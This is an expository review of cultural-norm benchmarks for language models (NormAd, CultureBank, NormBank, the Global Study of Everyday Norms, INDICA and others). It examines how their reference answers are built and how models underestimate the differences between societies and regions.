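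The norms may still be correct. Someone who has lived in two countries may notice customs that a lifelong resident takes for granted, and a recent arrival's knowledge may be as current as anyone's. The Atlas also doesn't rely on interviews alone. According to the Cultural Atlas' *Our Process* page, researchers begin with published sources and then interview community members, who later comment on the draft. Outside experts review each profile, SBS gives final approval, and researchers consider all later comments from the public.

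Mosaica says more than 200 community members contributed through interviews, an average of about three for each of its 76 profiles, which are more than 10,000 words long. Three informants and a good literature review can establish that a custom exists, but not what share of a country's people follow it. Mosaica says it chooses interviewees to represent a community's diversity when it makes training resources, but doesn't mention doing this for the cultural profiles.

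The responses of Indian, Chinese and Korean students in Rao and colleagues' study offer a little evidence that people from those countries agree with the labels. But the students saw only 12 stories per country, and each came with the value, which often hints at the answer. A stronger test would give the same items to residents of one country and migrants from it, then compare their answers. Research on acculturation, the changes people go through when they move between cultures, gives reason to expect some differences.

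NormAd's main regional finding also depends on how accurate the Atlas is. The best models did better on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from Muslim-majority and African countries. Rao and colleagues attribute this gap to the models, but some of it could come from the reference answers, if a guide written in Australia describes Britain or New Zealand more accurately than Somalia. The scores alone don't show how much each contributes.

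NormAd draws on the Atlas, which relies on migrants, but *JuICE*'s residence rule excludes most migrants. A model's scores on Bangladesh in the two benchmarks may therefore reflect the views of different Bangladeshis.

### Agreement levels from TikTok and Reddit

Rao and colleagues couldn't record how many people share a norm, because the Atlas doesn't provide figures. In *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to get such figures from social media. They collected 720,000 English comments from TikTok posts tagged "cultural difference" or "culture shock", and later added comments from Reddit.

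A language model extracted the group, the setting and the behaviour from each relevant comment, and marked whether the comment treated the behaviour as normal (1) or taboo (0). Shi and colleagues then grouped similar statements, kept groups with at least five statements and averaged the marks in each group to get the entry's agreement level. The level is 0.8 for the entry on Norwegians eating sweets only on Saturdays and 0.5 for the entry on tipping not being common or expected in Australia.

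*CultureBank* has about 23,000 such entries, each with a range of years. Many are about groups that a list of countries can't represent, such as Californians, Italian Americans and international students. Some are about people living in another culture, such as Americans confused by electricity bills in France.

The agreement level is a share of comments, not of the population. The commenters wrote in English, under posts about things somebody found surprising. Shi and colleagues point out that such posts overemphasise striking differences and miss the mundane. A comment from a member of the group counts the same as one from someone who visited for a week on holiday. The data therefore over-represent English speakers who travel, migrate or deal with foreigners, and the customs that surprise them.

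Most entries are also based on few comments. In the set that Shi and colleagues used for testing, 79% of entries had 20 or fewer. Even if 20 comments were a random sample of a population, and 12 of them agreed, support in that population could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

An intermediate level can also hide a difference in context. According to the Australian entry, people do tip in some high-end establishments, so its 0.5 could mean that Australians disagree about tipping, or that some commenters were thinking of cafes and others of expensive restaurants. Marking comments as "normal" or "taboo" also mixes how common a behaviour is with whether people approve of it, so a comment that tipping in Australia is rare but welcome fits neither mark.

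Shi and colleagues recorded disagreement carefully, but their summaries and one of their tests discard some of it. When comments in a group conflicted, they had the summarizing model include only the dominant opinion, so entries often give an agreement level without describing the minority's view. The test asks whether most people in the cultural group would agree with an entry, and the reference answer is "yes" only if the agreement level is above 0.5. The entry saying that tipping isn't customary in Australia doesn't pass that threshold, so a model that answers "yes" is marked wrong.

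The older GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on this test, scoring 65.4 out of 100 to GPT-4's 58.9. Shi and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a clear threshold for calling a practice common in many cases, and to GPT-4's greater caution in ambiguous ones. Their other test asks models for advice and has GPT-4 check whether the reply contains the content of the entry. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but it treats an entry with a level of 0.5 the same as one with a level of 1.0.

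### Groups below the national level, from Wikipedia

Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *No Culture Left Behind*, recorded which people each norm applies to. Their dataset, CultureAtlas, is unrelated to the Australian guide despite the similar name. They started from Wikipedia articles on topics such as holidays and dining etiquette in each country, followed links up to two steps away, and kept sentences that made general statements. A language model then filled in a profile for each statement, with fields for region, ethnic group, religion, age, gender, marital status and occupation.

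The result covers 1,089 states or provinces and 2,557 ethnic and linguistic groups. One statement is that in southern China, married people typically give red envelopes to unmarried people, mostly children, at Chinese New Year. Another is that mixing Mandarin into Shanghainese conversation is common, "especially among young people". Following NormAd's instructions for writing rules would have removed the region from the first statement, and its yes-or-no labels cannot record the emphasis on young people in the second.

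Fung and colleagues built a test by mixing true statements with false ones. A language model invented the false statements, GPT-4 removed the absurd ones, and a web search confirmed that no page supported the rest. Absence from the web is weaker evidence that a statement is false for some groups than for others. If a small community has a custom that matches an invented statement, but nobody has written about it online, the test counts a true statement as false.

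ChatGPT scored 93.1 out of 100 on this test in 2024, which left little room for improvement. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *CALM* (2026). Fung and colleagues also compared general statements with statements about specific groups, using Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. It scored 35.0 on statements that hold across a country, 22.1 on those about one region and 17.9 on those about one religion. These results fit the suspicion that national tests overstate what models know about particular communities. But the comparison used one weak model, and the general and specific statements covered different customs, which may explain some of the difference.

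Wikipedia's coverage is uneven. The dataset has about 42,400 statements specific to places within the United States and 18,400 for India. It has about 800 for Bangladesh, which has roughly half as many people as the United States, and none for Haiti, Jamaica or Kuwait. Regional detail is therefore greatest where people have written most on Wikipedia, and a country with no regional statements will look uniform even if its norms vary between regions.

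Fung and colleagues chose Wikipedia partly because its editors argue until they reach common ground, which makes the text cleaner but also makes it a poor source for studying disagreement. For example, the test treats it as true that Catalonia has "a strong social and political consensus" on policies supporting the Catalan language. Whether that consensus exists depends on how many people agree, which the dataset does not record.

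### Conditions of setting and role

*NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave annotators a setting and a behaviour, such as drinking coffee in a cafe. Instead of judging the behaviour, they described circumstances in which people would find it expected, okay or unexpected. Customers may drink coffee in a cafe, but a barista who is serving may not.

The collection has 155,000 norms with an average of 2.6 conditions each. The conditions cover people's roles and attributes (such as age or religion), what else they are doing, and the surroundings, including the country, the time and the weather. For example, an entry could label keeping shoes on in someone's home as okay for a removal worker but unexpected for a dinner guest who has just walked through snow.

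Ziems and colleagues wanted entries in which one extra fact reverses the judgement. For example, it is normally okay for a waiter to drink soda, and for people to drink soda while they work, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. The third judgement does not follow from the first two.

*NormBank* draws on a narrower group of people than its list of conditions suggests. All the annotators were English speakers living in the United States in 2022, and a language model had proposed many of the roles and behaviours they worked from. An entry that specifies another country usually records what someone in America believes about it.

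The entries also have no agreement levels. Ziems and colleagues did have other people review a sample, and by majority vote the reviewers found only about half of it fully correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge, rather than from applying different standards or picturing different occasions. For example, one annotator who seemed familiar with Cambodian New Year marked honouring one's ancestors on that day as normal, while another who didn't know the tradition marked it as unexpected. A vote among American annotators on such an entry would mostly measure how many of them had heard of the custom.

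## Benchmarks built from international surveys

The writer of an etiquette guide may mention that people in one country expect quiet on buses but leave buses out of the entry for another. Researchers who ask a few hundred people in each country the same question about buses can compare the answers. They also know how many people gave each answer and how much respondents disagree.

### The World Values Survey as a test

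In the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (2017 to 2022), researchers asked 94,728 people in 64 countries and territories the same 290 questions. *WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) turns the responses into more than 20 million test items. Each item combines facts about one respondent, such as country, education and whether they live in a town, with one of 239 questions. One question is how important leisure time is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 4. The reference answer is the one that respondent gave.

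Two people with the same description often answer differently, so Zhao and colleagues scored models on groups of answers. They used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers have to move to turn one response distribution into another. It multiplies the share of answers that have to move by how far they move on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose half of a group picks the lowest of four options and half picks the highest. A model that always picks the lowest is at a distance of 0.5, because half its answers would have to move the full length of the scale. A model that spreads its answers evenly over all four options is at about 0.17.

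GPT-3.5 Turbo did best of the four models that Zhao and colleagues tested. Its answers came within 0.2 of the human distribution on 75% of 36 questions and within 0.1 on 33%. The 0.2 threshold is lenient, since evenly spread answers pass it in the example above. The two smallest models did worse than evenly spread answers would have. Zhao and colleagues compared distributions for all respondents together and for urban and rural respondents separately, so their scores are of little use for judging whether a model can distinguish one country from another.

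Newer models can do this quite well for broad values. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, what share of adults in each of 40 countries would give each answer to ten of the survey's core items. They used the replies to place the countries on the survey's two axes, which run from traditional to secular and from security to self-expression. The average country lies 0.40 units from the centre of this map, and the models' placements were off by 0.15 to 0.24 units on average. Only three of the eight combinations of model and axis showed clear evidence of compression, meaning that a model's estimates differ less across societies than the measured averages do.

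The models reproduced change over time less accurately, typically capturing between 45% and 68% of the movement in the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction since about 2000. Social scientists have written about this map for decades, so the models may have learned countries' recent positions from text about the survey itself.

However, these results concern values and don't establish what a model knows about norms, such as whether people mind a colleague wearing headphones at work.

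### The Global Study of Everyday Norms

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, asked about that kind of behaviour directly. Between July 2023 and May 2024 they surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies, most of them countries. They combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios:

- **Behaviours:** arguing, laughing out loud, cursing, kissing, crying, singing, talking, flirting, listening to music on headphones, reading a newspaper, bargaining, eating, resting, shouting in anger, using a mobile phone
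- **Situations:** a funeral, a library, the workplace, a job interview, a restaurant, a public park, a city pavement, a bus, the cinema, a party

Each participant rated a random subset of the scenarios on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", which the team coded as −2.5 to +2.5. On average, about 54 people in each society rated each scenario. Because of ethics rules, the survey omitted the kissing items in Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, and also the flirting items in Kuwait.

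Every behaviour appears in every situation, so the design can separate the effect of the situation from that of the society. The situation matters far more. In MDU's press release *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), Kimmo Eriksson gives the example of headphones, which people all over the world consider inappropriate at a funeral but fine when walking down the street. According to *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, an account for general readers, different behaviours in one society vary much more in acceptability than one behaviour does across societies. A benchmark item that names the country but not the situation therefore omits the more informative of the two.

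How much is lost depends on the behaviour. The team also asked participants whether someone who disapproved of a scenario would mainly see it as vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking sense. The behaviour itself accounted for 91% of the variation in how often people chose "vulgar", but only 40% for "inconsiderate" and 21% for "lacks sense", with the rest depending on the situation. People find kissing about equally vulgar wherever it happens, but they find laughing out loud inconsiderate in a library and unobjectionable at a party.

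Eriksson and colleagues found that the more people in a society put preventing harm and protecting liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity, the more permissive its norms were overall, especially about vulgar behaviour. But these societies were stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. For example, societies with stricter norms about talking at the cinema tend to have looser ones about laughing in the park. A benchmark that gave each country a single score for strictness would get one of these norms wrong.

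Everyday norms also change slowly. Twenty-six of the societies had taken part in a similar survey between 2000 and 2003, and the average ratings had barely changed in twenty years. The small changes were mostly in the same direction across societies. Crying became more acceptable in all 22 societies in the main comparison, and using headphones in all but one, while flirting became less acceptable in about four fifths of them. Reference answers from such a survey should stay usable for some years, although those about behaviours that depend on new technology, such as using headphones, may become outdated sooner.

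### How well models estimate the averages

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used the Global Study's averages as reference answers. They told each model to imagine that people from a named society had rated a scenario on the −2.5 to +2.5 scale, and to estimate the average rating. Each model gave five estimates for each of about 13,500 combinations of society and scenario.

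Asking models to forecast people's survey answers probably gives them a good chance of matching those answers. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in several ways. Three of the models came closest to the survey's answers when the prompt asked them to predict what a person from a given country would say, rather than to answer as that person.

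For each scenario, Eriksson and his co-authors divided the standard deviation of a model's estimates across societies by the standard deviation of the survey averages. A ratio below 1 means the model compresses the differences between societies. They also measured the correlation between estimates and averages across societies, which is 1 if the model gets the pattern of differences exactly right and about 0 if its estimates are unrelated to the real pattern. An invented example with four societies and one scenario, laughing out loud on a bus, shows that a model can do well on either measure and badly on the other.

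| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Society D | Ratio of spreads | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey average | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Model 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Model 1 ranks the societies correctly but halves every difference between them, while Model 2 produces the right amount of variation but assigns it to the wrong societies.

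Two other measures compare a model with one society at a time, across all the scenarios. Suppose people in a society give three scenarios average ratings of −1, 0 and 1, and a model estimates −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The average error is 0.5 points. The offset, which is the average error with its sign kept, is −0.5, so the model makes the society look half a point stricter than it is. Subtracting the offset from the model's estimates removes all the error in this example.

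These are the results for the four models, averaged over scenarios or societies:

| Model | Ratio of spreads | Correlation across societies | Average error | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.87 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.68 | −0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.85 | −0.44 |

All four models underestimated the differences between societies and overestimated how strict people were. Their estimates for a scenario had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.29 points across societies, less than half that of the survey, which implies a survey figure of around 0.6. The best average correlation, 0.33, corresponds to only about a tenth of the variance between societies.

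Some of the mismatch comes from the survey, because an average of 54 ratings is uncertain. Eriksson and colleagues estimated this noise by splitting each society's respondents in half and comparing the halves. Correcting for it raised the ratios to between 0.47 and 0.54. The correlations, which they also corrected for inconsistency in the models' answers, rose to between 0.26 and 0.40.

Within a single society, the same models' estimates correlated strongly with the survey averages across the 150 scenarios, at 0.83 to 0.87. Similarly, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* found that six models estimated Americans' norms better than the average person did across 555 everyday scenarios. Models can do well within each society but poorly across societies because societies agree so much. A program that always gave the world average for a scenario, whatever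 the country, would also correlate strongly with the survey in most places, but its estimates would not differ between societies. A benchmark that scores each country separately can't distinguish that program from one that accounts for differences between countries.

Within a society, the models' estimates covered a range 1.3 to 1.6 times as wide as that of people's average ratings, so the models were not simply avoiding extreme numbers. They overestimated the differences between situations and underestimated those between societies.

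### Whether compression is a separate mistake

Eriksson and colleagues treat the size of the differences and their pattern as separate questions, but the best size for a forecaster to predict depends on how well it can predict the pattern. Someone who is unsure which societies are stricter makes smaller errors by keeping every estimate near the average. If the overall level is right, the squared error is lowest when the ratio of the model's standard deviation to the measured one equals the correlation between the model's estimates and the measured values. For example, if the measured standard deviation is 1 and the correlation is 0.3, the average squared error is 0.91 at a ratio of 0.3, 0.95 at 0.5, and 1.40 at 1.

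By this standard, ratios of 0.43 to 0.49 are, if anything, too high for models whose correlations are around 0.3. Scaling up their estimates to match the real differences between societies would make the estimates less accurate. The compression still misleads people who ask a chatbot how much two countries differ, because the answer will usually be too small. But the more basic problem is that the models' answers contain little accurate information about which societies differ from which.

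The study can't show whether the models lack this information or have it but fail to use it when prompted this way. Asking directly how appropriate a behaviour was in the named society, or using a scale from 0 to 100, left the ratios between 0.41 and 0.55 on a subset of 30 scenarios.

### Kissing, talking and the preregistered tests

The averages combine behaviours with very different correlations. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models' correlations followed a similar order.

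Eriksson and colleagues noticed this pattern, and the compression, while exploring GPT-5's answers. Because patterns found that way can be flukes, they preregistered two hypotheses before querying the other three models, publicly recording the hypotheses and the rules for deciding whether they held. For compression, they predicted that the average ratio of spreads and its whole margin of error would be below 1. This held for all three models, and no margin of error extended above 0.55.

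The other hypothesis was that models would do better on scenarios that people associate with vulgarity. Models might do better on these merely because societies disagree about them more, which gives models more of a pattern to detect, so the test adjusted for how much the survey averages varied. This hypothesis also held for all three models, with correlations between vulgarity and accuracy of 0.51, 0.54 and 0.48 after the adjustment.

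A possible explanation is that people write a lot about whether couples may kiss in public in different countries, and hardly ever about whether passengers may talk on a bus. Zhou and colleagues' point that people seldom mention the most ordinary norms would then apply to the text that models learn from, as well as to datasets collected from the web. However, the 150 scenarios are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because vulgarity depends mostly on the behaviour and there were only 15 behaviours. The result held when any one of them was removed, at least for GPT-5, but a different set might give a different result.

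### Prompts in local languages

The main prompts were in English, whereas respondents had answered in their own languages. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, prompting the models in a language that the survey had used in each society. Accuracy improved modestly, with the average error falling by 0.02 to 0.11 points and the correlations rising by 0.04 to 0.12. The differences between societies in the models' answers grew more noticeably. Claude's ratio of spreads, for example, rose from 0.41 to 0.82, which removed 69% of its shortfall from 1. The other models' shortfalls shrank by 22% to 53%.

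Wider differences aren't necessarily more accurate. A model may use the scale differently in Turkish and German, which would widen the gap between its estimates for Turkey and Germany regardless of what it knew about people in either country. To check, the researchers prompted the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. The extra variation from using each country's own language matched the survey better in two of the four models. Claude's estimated differences between the countries nearly doubled but matched the measured ones no better.

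Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner comparison, since respondents in both filled in the same Arabic questionnaire. For each one-point increase in the measured difference between the two countries, a perfect model's estimated difference would also rise by one point. The four models' estimates changed by between −0.02 and 0.10 points in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 points in Arabic.

This result covers only one pair of countries and at most 28 scenarios, and it excludes kissing, the behaviour on which models did best. Still, it suggests that writing to a chatbot in Arabic may not be enough for it to pick up local norms.

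### Rich countries and poor ones

After each society's offset was subtracted, the models' errors tended to be smaller in societies that score higher on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy (correlations of −0.52 to −0.77). But development itself may not explain this pattern. High-scoring societies also tended to have more typical norms and to draw sharper distinctions between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, and models made smaller errors in societies with either feature.

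When Eriksson and colleagues included both sharp distinctions and development in the analysis, the link with development shrank to between −0.17 and 0.15 on the same standardized scale. It remained statistically distinguishable from zero only for GPT-5 and Gemini. The two features are so closely correlated (0.71) that the data can't fully separate them, so models' answers may still be somewhat more accurate for rich countries.

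Models exaggerate the differences between scenarios, so they come closest to human ratings in societies where the average ratings really are far apart. Careless answers bring the averages closer together, because random ticks pull each one towards the middle of the scale. In the Global Study, the share of participants who passed an attention check varied widely between societies. Some of the models' apparent ignorance of particular countries may therefore reflect the quality of the survey data there. The correction for noise doesn't remove this problem, because careless respondents would pull the averages together in both halves of a sample.

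The models' ratings also leaned Western when the prompt named no society. In three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to those the same model gave for the United States. Claude's were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. The default ratings were further from what Americans told the survey. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how close their measured norms were to the default ratings, the United States came between 4th and 24th.

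### Who answered and what an average hides

The Global Study has many participants, but they don't represent national populations. Its collaborators recruited people through email, social media and survey companies. In the average society, 70% of the respondents were students, and the mean age was 28. A reference answer for Bangladesh or Peru therefore mainly reflects the views of young, educated people whom a researcher could reach online.

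Three checks bear on how much this matters:

- The survey also measured belief in God and two kinds of social values, and its society averages for these correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys. That is reassuring about values, but everyday norms could differ more between students and everyone else.
- In the 54 societies with enough students, averages for students alone were almost identical to those for the full sample, with a correlation of 0.98. This shows less than it seems to, because the students are part of the full sample and usually most of it. The other respondents were volunteers too, so the check says little about retired farmers.
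- When the prompt asked GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general, its correlation with the students' averages was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt. Naming the wrong population in the prompt therefore explains little of the poor result.

Eriksson and colleagues also tested models only on averages. An average rating of 0 for singing on a bus could mean that everyone in a society is nearly indifferent, or that half find it extremely appropriate and half extremely inappropriate. A model that estimates 0 is scored as correct in both cases. The difference would matter to a visitor, because singing would bother hardly anyone in the first society but half the passengers in the second.

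The survey includes the individual ratings needed to test this. With 54 respondents, a share of 60% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is imprecise but enough to distinguish an even split from near-agreement. But nobody asked the four models for a response distribution, so their scores don't measure how well they can predict variation within a culture.

### The same flattening in life satisfaction

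Compression also appears outside etiquette, in predictions of life satisfaction. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) asked four models to predict how satisfied each of 64,000 World Values Survey respondents from 64 countries was with life, based on the person's country, income, health, education and other details. The models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, all smaller or older than those in the norms study.

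The researchers then estimated how much satisfaction differed by country among otherwise similar people, with the United States as the baseline. If two people had the same income, health and job, but the one in Peru reported a satisfaction of 8 and the one in the United States reported 7, the country effect for Peru would be +1. These effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 in the survey, but mostly stayed between −0.5 and +0.5 in the models' predictions, and between −0.2 and +0.2 for Llama. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru were more satisfied than their circumstances would suggest, but the models gave those countries effects near zero or below it. Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, which had the lowest scores, were only slightly below average in the models' predictions.

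An ordinary regression fitted to part of the survey predicted individuals' life satisfaction with an average error of 1.37 points, compared with 1.57 to 1.80 for the models. The regression had the advantage of learning from actual respondents, so the comparison shows that the details contained usable information that the models missed. Naming the country in the prompt didn't stop models from flattening countries on life satisfaction, which is a quite different kind of question from those about kissing and talking. Because life satisfaction isn't a norm, the result can't confirm the findings on those questions.

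Training models on survey answers may not fix this. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small open models on World Values Survey responses from 14 countries, then had them answer as people with particular nationalities, ages and levels of education. All six came closer to the real respondents' answers, but their answers for people from different countries became much more alike. On a measure where 0 means identical answers and real respondents score 37.9, the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards.

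The 37.9 figure includes disagreement between individuals as well as between countries, so we can't tell from the drop which of the two the models lost. But how Zhang and colleagues scored closeness helps explain the drop. They compared each answer with one real respondent's, which on a yes-or-no question rewards a model for always giving the majority's answer, just as a single reference answer does.

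## Studies that sample several groups within one country

A national average doesn't show whether people in Punjab and Tamil Nadu follow the same customs. To find out, researchers have to ask people from several parts of a country the same questions. Most studies of variation within countries have compared regions. For *IndoCulture* (2024), local people in 11 Indonesian provinces wrote test questions about their own customs, and models generally did better on some provinces, such as Bali and West Java, than on others. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in models' knowledge of the 13 regions of metropolitan France.

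These benchmarks test whether a model knows what is distinctive about a region. *Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) also measured how often the regions agree with each other. Its benchmark, INDICA, covers everyday life in India.

### How INDICA gets its reference answers

The team divided India into North, South, East, West and Central. GPT-4 suggested topics from a catalogue that anthropologists use to classify cultures, and drafted most of the questions. After editing, the team had 611 questions about gifts, greetings, festivals, food, clothes, school, money and traffic.

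They then recruited 25 people, five from each region, through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each person had spent more than half their life in the region and answered all 611 questions in their own words. The questions were split into 41 forms that took 20 to 67 minutes each, so each person needed between about 14 and 46 hours to answer them all.

A region has a reference answer if at least four of its five respondents gave answers with the same meaning. GPT-4o sorted the answers first, and two of the researchers checked every case. On 96 questions no region reached consensus, and the team dropped these. The remaining 515 questions have 1,630 regional reference answers between them, for example:

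| Question | North | South | East | West | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common gift for new parents | jewellery | bangles | clothes | clothes | jewellery and sweets |
| When shops most often offer discounts | Diwali | Diwali and Pongal | Durga Puja | Diwali | Diwali |
| Gesture for being full after a meal | touching the stomach | no consensus | touching the stomach | touching the stomach | no consensus |
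| Whether vehicles may have tinted windows | no | no | no | no | no |

Two regions count as agreeing only if their answers describe exactly the same practice. For example, when the question is which fabrics are auspicious for celebrations, "silk" and "silk and cotton" count as a disagreement.

### What the 39.4% counts

The study's abstract reports that only 39.4% of questions produced agreement across all five regions. That percentage is 52 of the 132 questions on which every region had an internal consensus. On the other 383 questions, at least one region had no reference answer to compare. The 52 questions are about 10% of all 515.

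Neither figure measures how much of Indian custom is shared nationally. The 39.4% leaves out every question on which a region was split, and in the 10%, a split within one region counts as a difference between regions. It is also harder for all five regions to agree than for two, and each pair of regions agreed on between 60% and 68% of the questions on which both had an answer.

Madhusudan and colleagues use both bases for their percentages. Their figures for separate subjects, such as 22.6% for traffic (12 of 53) and 1.8% for festivals (2 of 109), are shares of all the questions on that subject. Comparing them with the 39.4%, which uses the other basis, would wrongly suggest that every subject was below average. An appendix on how often the researchers overruled GPT-4o gives different totals again, with agreement on 49 of 106 questions.

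The INDICA study concludes that everyday cultural knowledge in India is "predominantly regional, not national". But a regional norm requires agreement within the region. Across 611 questions and five regions, people from the same region reached consensus, meaning at least four of five gave the same answer, in only 1,630 of 3,055 cases (53%). AlKhamissi and colleagues' objection to treating countries as cultures therefore applies to INDICA's regions too.

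### How much disagreement chance would produce

With five respondents per region, two regions can get different reference answers even if their populations are identical. Suppose that 70% of people in every region follow one practice and 30% follow another. (In its instructions to GPT-4, the team asked for topics on which at least 70% of a group would agree.) The chance that at least four of a region's five respondents name the common practice is

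5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.528

and the chance that at least four name the rarer one is

5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.031

The region therefore reaches consensus about 56% of the time, and in 94.5% of those cases the consensus matches the common practice. If all five regions reach consensus, the chance that all five match it is about 0.945⁵, or 75%. In the other 25% of cases, the regions appear to differ even though they do not.

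The result depends heavily on how evenly people are split:

| Split in every region | One region reaches consensus | All five reach consensus | Regions appear to disagree, if all five reach consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 42% | 1.4% | 68% |
| 70–30 | 56% | 5.5% | 25% |
| 80–20 | 74% | 23% | 4% |
| 90–10 | 92% | 66% | 0.3% |

In INDICA, all five regions reached internal consensus on 132 of the 611 questions, and they disagreed with one another on 80 of those 132, or 60.6%. If the assumptions hold, sampling error explains at most about a tenth of the 80 disagreements. Chance would produce the most false disagreements with a split of about 72–28 on every question, and even then it would produce only around eight in 611 questions. A 60–40 split on every question could produce a percentage as high as 60.6%, but all five regions would then have reached consensus on only eight or nine questions,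 not 132.

The assumptions are that each person names exactly one of two practices, that the split between the two is the same in every region, that each region's respondents are an independent random sample of its people, and that the researchers sort the answers correctly. INDICA violates at least two of these assumptions.

One serious problem under the strict matching rule is that respondents could name several things. Suppose everyone in India names silk as an auspicious fabric, and 70% of people in every region also name cotton. Every region would reach consensus on silk, and each would have a 53% chance of also including cotton in its reference answer. All five answers would be identical only about 6% of the time. The other 94% of cases would be counted as a regional difference, even though the regions are the same.

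The appendix gives some idea of how much the rule matters. GPT-4o, instructed to count the regions as agreeing if they all shared at least one item, found agreement on 75 of 106 questions (71%). The researchers reduced this to 49 (46%). Some of the 26 reversals probably corrected mistakes by GPT-4o, but others may be cases like silk and cotton.

The respondents weren't a random sample either, and the same 25 people answered every question. If three of the five southerners grew up in the same city, that city's customs would strongly influence South India's answers to all 611 questions, and adding more questions wouldn't help. East India had a reference answer for 276 of the 515 questions, compared with 354 for West India, and Madhusudan and colleagues suggest this is because the East is more diverse. One or two eastern respondents who had unusual habits or gave vague answers could also have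 lowered the East's count.

Some of the differences are surely real. For harvest festival games, the southern answer was jallikattu, a bull-taming sport, and the central answer was flying kites. But the study can't show how many of the 80 disagreements are real. A team could have collected the same total of 15,275 answers by asking 50 people in each region roughly 61 questions each. It could then have recorded the share of people who gave each answer, instead of discarding questions on which people were split. The margin of error on a 70% share would have been about 13 percentage points.

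### How well models know the regions

To test models, the team added the region to each question, as in "In South India, what is the most common gift given to new parents?" This produced 1,630 questions, one for each reference answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each question 30 times, using one sentence each time, and Gemini 3.0 Flash graded the replies. A reply scored 1 if it described the same practice as the reference answer with nothing significant missing or added, 0.5 if it was partly correct, and 0 if it was wrong.

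The models' replies were fully correct 13.4% to 20.9% of the time. With half marks for partly correct replies, the models scored 49.5% to 52.6%. Only 10.6% to 17.8% of replies were wrong.

The low share of fully correct replies is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems, because the grader was told to mark a reply as only partly correct if it added anything to the reference answer, even something true. In a sample of 100 partly correct replies from Claude, 89 had no fault other than saying too much. For example, one reference answer was that pupils stay in their classroom while the teachers move around. A model that said this but added that pupils in some secondary schools move for specialised subjects got half marks, so the scoring penalises a model for mentioning variation within a region.

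Some of the additions may have been false. When asked which colours people in West India avoid on religious holidays, Claude gave the reference answer, black, but added claims about white, mourning periods, Tuesdays and Saturdays. The grader could compare replies only with the respondents' consensus, so it couldn't distinguish accurate detail from invention. Between 13% and 21% of replies were fully correct, and between 82% and 89% weren't wrong, so the share of acceptable replies could be anywhere between those two ranges.

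### Which region stands in for India

Another INDICA test measures which regions' answers models choose when the question doesn't name a region. It uses the 79 questions on which at least three regions had different reference answers. The model gets these answers as options in a multiple-choice question about "Indian cultural practices", with no region labels. Each choice earns a point for the option's region, or half a point each if two regions share the option, as East and West do with clothes for new parents. INDICA then compares each region's share of the points with the roughly 20% it would get if the model chose at random.

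All eight models favoured Central and North India. On average, Central India got 37% more points than expected and North India 21% more. West India got 27% fewer, East India 18% fewer and South India 12% fewer.

The statistical evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Madhusudan and colleagues report that the pattern is highly significant in every model, but they counted 30 runs of 79 questions as 2,370 separate choices. If a model gave the same answer in all 30 runs, it made only 79 choices. Dividing the reported test statistics by 30 to correct for this gives values between 2.7 and 7.0, below the usual significance threshold of about 9.5. Models vary their answers somewhat, so the correct values are higher, but probably much closer to these than to the reported ones. The agreement between the eight models is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had answered different questions.

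It is also unclear what an unbiased model would do. If someone asks about India as a whole, it is reasonable to answer with the most widespread practice, which would favour regions with more people and regions whose customs are common elsewhere. North and Central India agreed with each other more than any other pair of regions, so a model that gave the most typical answer might well give one they share. This can't be the whole explanation, because West India also agreed with both fairly often, yet it did worst.

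Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that models favour these regions because most Indian-language text on the web is in Hindi and because Hindi media and Bollywood are influential. They didn't test this explanation, and Bollywood is based in Mumbai, on the west coast.

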